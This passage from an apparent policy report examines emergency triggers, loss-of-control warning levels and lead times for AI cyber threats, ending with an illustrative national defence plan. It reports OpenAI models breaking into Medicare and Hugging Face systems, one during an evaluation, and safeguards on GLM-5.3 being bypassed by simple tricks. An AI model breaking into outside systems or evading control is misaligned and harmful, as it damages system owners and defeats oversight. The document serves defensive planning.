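### Plans for what happens after the report

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response. In such an incident, people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system that is acting on its own. Governments and developers also disagreed about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and what the best warning signs were. The report recommends that they agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and rehearse escalation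 procedures.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has since proposed a scale of warning levels. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators, such as deception, resistance to being shut down and taking resources without permission. The levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of these, to 5, where attempts to regain control no longer work. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products in use, and level 3 requires several such incidents with a consistent pattern.

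The Medicare breach shows how hard these levels could be to apply. A month later, two other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Two break-ins could be isolated incidents or the start of a pattern. All the models were working inside OpenAI, not for customers, so people could also dispute whether the incidents count at either level. The proposal leaves specific protective measures to later publications, so reaching a higher level doesn't yet require anyone to act.

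Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think countries won't agree on serious limits until a crisis forces them to. In Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they therefore want governments to draft agreements now and keep them ready. They cite an amendment to phase out certain gases used in refrigeration, which the United States had drafted years before countries adopted it in 2016. The drafts would come in separable parts, so negotiators could pick the ones that suited the crisis.

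At home, they recommend emergency powers that take effect automatically under preset conditions. A government could then demand data from companies quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to the courts and public scrutiny. This is one of the few proposals that ties a trigger directly to a protective step, but it doesn't specify the trigger. If countries won't sign the ready-made treaties until a disaster happens, the treaties can protect people only against later disasters.

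Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, points out that Australia's crisis framework assigns each kind of hazard to a minister and a department but has no category for AI. The nearest category is cyber incidents, defined as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. A chatbot that coached somebody through making a biological weapon would affect none of these, so officials might follow the wrong plan and call in the wrong people. Grundy and Sadler want a separate plan that specifies who can order a model restricted or a service paused, and want officials to get to know AI companies and data-centre operators before a crisis.

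The Medicare breach only partly tests their argument, because an agent that breaks into a website does fit the cyber category. But it supports their point about contacts, because OpenAI evidently either lacked a better way to reach the right officials than a public inbox, or had one and did not use it.

### Which governments already have a protective step?

China has gone further than most governments. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang and colleagues describe. In September, a national standards committee issued guidance that divides incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery.

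China also has a trigger that can stop an AI release, but it was designed for other risks and would need a new indicator to cover catastrophic ones. Companies must register public AI services that could influence opinion, and pass a security assessment, before release. A related standard covers 31 risks, mostly to do with forbidden content, discrimination, fair business and individual rights. Zhang and colleagues propose adding tests for catastrophic risks and requiring each developer to have a frontier safety framework with thresholds above its current model's abilities. The regulator could then refuse to register a model that failed.

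Governments can also act without a trigger. In early 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in government agencies and state-owned companies soon after it became popular. They were concerned about data security, and a national cybersecurity body warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete important files. But OpenClaw was new and the government gave up little by restricting it, so this example doesn't show that officials would act as quickly against a product that much of the economy depended on.

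International efforts are at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. None of these topics specifies when a government has to act.

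In September, Axios reported that the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. A channel could help prevent a warning from sitting in an unread email, since each side would know whom to call. But unless the two governments also agree in advance on what they will do after a call, officials will have to decide during the emergency.

### Should governments build capacities before agreeing on thresholds?

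Mengesha and colleagues question whether governments should start with triggers. Countries can argue for years about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and meanwhile nobody prepares. They can also prepare for the wrong event. Britain put influenza at the top of its list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not anticipate a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did.

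They propose *capability-based planning*, which American and British emergency planners already use for other hazards. A capability here is something a government can do, such as restricting access to a model, rather than something an AI model can do. Planners collect a wide range of scenarios without ranking them by likelihood. For each one, they ask whether a given capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do. The most valuable capabilities help in many scenarios.

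The full exercise would rate 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the concentration of power. In the pilot, the researchers did the rating themselves, covering only 13 capabilities and rating each at most twice. A government could reliably improvise only one of the 13. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that lacked any one of them might be unable to respond properly. Getting institutions to work together, at home and abroad, ranked first under most of the methods the researchers tried for setting priorities. If a larger study confirmed this, governments could start there before settling their disagreements.

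Cheap preparations can be worth funding even when officials disagree about which AI crisis is likely. Suppose an emergency team with contacts at every major developer costs $20 million a year and would save $1 billion in any of four kinds of crisis. One official thinks each kind has a 1% chance of happening this year. Another gives a cyberattack a 4% chance and the other three almost none. Both expect the team to save about $40 million, twice its cost, so both should fund it.

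Australia has taken a step of this kind. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* tells government bodies to strengthen their ordinary cybersecurity because advanced AI makes known flaws and old systems more dangerous. These improvements are worth making whatever the threshold for a dangerous model is, and they might have prevented the Medicare breach.

Using a capacity is a separate decision from building it, though, and can be far more expensive. Suppose that taking a widely used model offline would cost $5 billion and prevent a loss of $100 billion. By the cost-loss rule, the government should do it once the chance of that loss passes 5%. If one official puts the chance at 8% and another at 2%, they will disagree about what to do, however well both have prepared, and will again be arguing about a threshold, this time during an emergency.

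The pilot hints at the same problem, though it has too few ratings to be more than suggestive. Mobilising institutions was rated as able to stop a crisis altogether in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting the deployment of AI models, which did best. The widely useful capacities are therefore mostly not the ones that could stop a crisis, and a step that could, such as withdrawing a model, is more likely to be costly and disputed.

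Other emergencies provide stronger evidence that capacity is not enough. Lee County had open roads and room in its shelters, and American bank supervisors had failing banks on their watch lists and the power to intervene, but both acted late. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't determine when to invest in a capability that might be needed only later. They recommend revisiting the plans at agreed signposts, so the plans would still need triggers.

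So the objection is a good reason to start with inexpensive capacities, but not to put off setting thresholds. A government could begin with a trigger whose action causes little disruption. When a developer reports that one of its agents has broken into an outside system, the national cybersecurity agency could be required to contact the system's owner that day. The owner would then take the affected part offline until it had fixed the flaw, unless a named official recorded a reason to leave it running. Under this rule, the Medicare website's spending statistics would have been unavailable for a few days.

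## Is there enough time between an AI warning and the harm?

A plan with a clear trigger, an official ready to act and available funding can still fail if the harm arrives before the response is complete. Evacuation managers avoid this by estimating the clearance time, which is how long it takes to get everyone out, and counting back from the hazard's expected arrival to decide when to order people to leave. For AI misuse, planners can count back from the day a dangerous capability reaches people whom no developer can monitor or cut off.

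### Why there may be a window

The first model with a new capability is usually expensive to build, so it tends to belong to one of a few rich developers, who can filter its answers and choose its users. Training then gets cheaper, other developers catch up, and eventually one of them publishes a model's parameters. Pilz, Heim and Brown described this pattern in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Greater efficiency gives more people access to existing capabilities, but it also helps the richest developers discover new ones first.

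*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) concludes that society should use the interval to make harmful uses harder, defend against them and prepare to recover. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments can't hold back the spread of capabilities for long, so they should use the buffer to build defences.

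*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, applies the argument to hacking. It describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed systems. Attacks may also get cheaper once an open-weight model can carry them out. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

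### How long is it?

Two estimates from late 2026 of how far open-weight models trail closed ones differ by a factor of about two. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, matched the cyber ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap in general ability at 93 days on 3 December, because the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on about 1 September. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a four-month estimate from May, also for general ability.

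| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight models since January, on a general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in simulated attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
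| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 64 days when its parameters came out, 93 days a month later |

Barry's and Raschka's results differ partly because Barry measured hacking and Raschka measured general ability. But hacking ability does not always spread more slowly than general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind closed models at hacking than it was overall, matching one from February 2026 at hacking and one from December 2025 overall.

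The two estimates also concern different models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's followed on 4 November. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports early test results which suggested that Kimi might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3. The gap in hacking may therefore have narrowed since October.

Raschka counts from the date a closed model becomes publicly available, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Defenders with access to a restricted model therefore have longer than his figure. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions but only four to six months on public ones, possibly because developers tuned their models to the public tests.

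Raschka's 64 days is more useful for planning than his 93, because the 93-day gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, while the time to prepare for a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro ended when its parameters were released. Such gaps don't follow a steady trend either. AISI's gap for hacking shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months, while Epoch AI's gap for general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

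### The lead-time condition

Suppose the trigger is the appearance of the first closed model with a dangerous capability. The lead time is then the whole window, and the response is on time only if

detection time + decision time + action time < window.

Detection covers testing the model and agreeing on what the results mean. Action covers everything until the defences work, so for software it includes installing a fix as well as writing it.

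Say that it takes one month to detect the capability, one to decide what to do and three to do it. These are assumed figures, but they show how sensitive the plan is to the window:

| Window | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 1 month to spare |
| 3 months | 5 months | 2 months late |
| 64 days | 5 months | Nearly 3 months late |

Deciding in advance could cut the decision time from a month to a day. With a three-month window, the defence would still be about a month late, because detection and action alone take four months. The trigger therefore has to be tied to an earlier signal, such as a model completing half of a simulated attack, or a developer's test results for an unreleased model. Like the readiness trigger on the Jamuna, this signal should set off the cheaper steps first.

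Planners also don't know how long the next window will be. If all lengths from three to seven months are equally likely, a five-month response would finish in time in only half of cases. A response would have to take no more than 3.4 months to finish in time in nine cases out of ten.

But late defences can still be useful. In the example with a three-month window, work starts at the end of the second month. If operators protect their systems at a steady rate over the next three months, a third of the systems will be safe when the open-weight model appears. The plan can ensure that this third includes hospitals and power companies.

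### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing to use it for defense.

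The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and better techniques for steering models and filtering out their mistakes.

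The head start lasted a little under five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, has a commercial interest in that comparison. But if the two models were roughly equal, a five-month response that began on the day of Anthropic's announcement would have finished slightly after the head start ended.

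The 10,000 figure is also the number of vulnerabilities found. Attackers can exploit a vulnerability until someone has written a fix and users have installed it, and nobody has published a comparable count of vulnerabilities whose fixes have been installed.

Much of Glasswing looks improvised. Fasano and colleagues describe the limited release as a choice Anthropic made because it expected the capability to spread. Anthropic does not appear to have published in advance a trigger requiring a restricted release, or a rule for who would get access and for how long. It still acted quickly, but the next developer in the same position could decide differently, and defenders who were left out had no agreed criteria to appeal to.

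Other parts of the response did rest on an existing rule. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect users who are slow to update. In May it made an exception because of the urgency across the software industry. This let other defenders learn from Mozilla's work but put users who had not updated at some risk.

Funding was a weaker point. The personal blog post *a year to fix security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which ran a similar project called Daybreak, both turned their projects into paid products after the initial funding. The volunteers who maintain much of the software that companies depend on may be unable to pay for them for as long as the work lasts.

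Defenders can also lose access to a model because of its safeguards. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. It could do this only because a good enough open-weight model already existed. A defender needs to arrange an exemption from such safeguards before an emergency.

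### The PHP flaws of October

The window can be far shorter when a particular flaw becomes known. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, security researchers who had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws in it, and the PHP project shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

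Word leaked before the fixes were ready. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

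Security researchers customarily report a flaw privately and give the software's maintainers time to fix it before publishing. This custom existed before the leak, but it works only while the flaw is secret. After the leak, website owners who could not yet install a fix could only restrict access or accept the risk. Those who restricted access seem to have decided to do so that day. With a plan, they could have known in advance which leaks justified restricting access and who could approve it.

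Publishing a security fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the fix. Ament and colleagues tested this by giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. Setting up the experiment cost over $100,000. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed.

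Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If Mozilla publishes a fix just after one update, users may wait seven days to receive it, and an attacker who needs two days to work out how to exploit the flaw has five left to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them. A response that needs a month for detection and another for a decision would come too late.

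People disagree about how much harm follows when the window closes. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier view that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's parameters in April. He expected more attacks but no sudden jump in risk, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, a criminal with the Firefox attack still has to get people to visit the page. But by the end of October, after a run of critical flaws including those in PHP, he was "nervous about" this view.

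Evidence since then shows more attacks but does not settle the argument. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, including some built on cheap open models. It also said that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). If harm builds gradually after a model spreads, defences that arrive a month or two late still prevent much of it.

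### An illustrative plan for cyber defence

The plan below is an illustration for a medium-sized country. No government has adopted it, and its scores, deadlines and sums are only examples. It uses an institute that tests AI models and a national cybersecurity agency, both of which many countries have or could create. The finance ministry puts $100 million in a reserve that the agency can draw on as soon as a trigger is met.

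| Stage | Trigger | Action | Who acts | Reserved money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Any model, released or not, completes half the steps in a secret set of simulated network attacks | List the most important systems, sign contracts with repair teams and arrange defenders' access to restricted models | Cybersecurity agency | $5 million |
| Head start | A closed model completes a whole simulated attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts | Audit and repair the listed systems and the software they depend on, most important first | Cybersecurity agency and software maintainers | $60 million |
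| Spread | An open-weight model achieves the same score, or someone steals the parameters of a closed model that has | Install critical fixes within 48 hours and disconnect systems that can't be fixed | Operators of essential services, supervised by their regulators | $30 million |
| Leak | Details of a critical flaw become public before users can get a fix | Warn operators within four hours, and restrict access to affected systems | The agency's duty officer and the systems' owners | $5 million |

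The first three stages normally happen in order, but a leak can happen at any time. The testing institute declares the first three triggers, and the duty officer declares a leak. Each action goes ahead unless, within a day, the head of the agency publishes a reason for skipping it. If the institute can't tell within a week whether a model has met one of the first two triggers, the agency acts as if it has.

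The early stage is meant to meet the lead-time condition. Suppose the institute takes a week to confirm a result, the agency takes a week to start and the work takes 90 days. The total is 104 days, too long for a window of either 93 or 64 days. If six weeks of the work is drawing up lists and signing contracts, and the agency finishes this in the Prepare stage, the Head start stage needs only 62 days, which just fits into 64.

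The cost-loss rule gives each stage its own threshold. If preparation would save $250 million once attackers had the capability, the $5 million is worth spending at any probability above 2%. If the repairs in the second stage would prevent $1 billion in damage, they are worth making at any probability above 6%.

The stop rule depends on the state of the defences, because nobody can recall published parameters and so the capability won't go away. The Head start stage ends when auditors check a random sample of the listed systems and find all the critical fixes on at least 95% of them. The Spread stage ends when auditors have also used the best open-weight model to attack a sample of systems and failed to get in. The restrictions after a leak end for each system once its owner has installed the fix and checked for intruders. If no open-weight model has reached the score a year after the Head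 start stage began, the agency must publish a case for any further spending.

The plan could fail in several places:

- The tests may mislead. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a high score could overstate what a model can do against a well-protected company. The error can also go the other way. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by an American consultancy, warns that testing a model by itself understates the danger, because attackers combine it with other software and tools.
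- The institute may find out too late. The first two triggers depend on developers sharing results from unreleased models, and a foreign developer may refuse. A domestic one may be slow to admit a result that will restrict its sales.
- There may be no gap between closed and open models. An open-weight developer could reach the capability first, or thieves could copy a closed model the week it is finished.
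- Attackers may not need an open-weight model. The hackers who spied on critical infrastructure with Claude Code in 2025 were using a closed product.
- The repairs may help attackers. Every public fix shows where a flaw was, so a $60 million programme could produce thousands of hints while small organisations are still installing last month's updates.
- AI may find flaws faster than people can repair them. More money for audits would then only lengthen the queue, and the agency would do better to spend it on maintainers.

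The plan offers the least protection against a developer's own systems. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased, so the months that outsiders would need to catch up did not protect the company. The attack also began during an evaluation that should have provided a warning about dangerous capabilities, which left no lead time.

For such harms, the trigger has to be the start of testing, whatever the results. Before the first test, the developer would have to isolate the model from outside networks, monitor it live and give a named person the power to shut it down. The Leak stage could limit the damage afterwards, but only if the developer noticed the break-in and told somebody, and in the Medicare case OpenAI took 54 days to notice.
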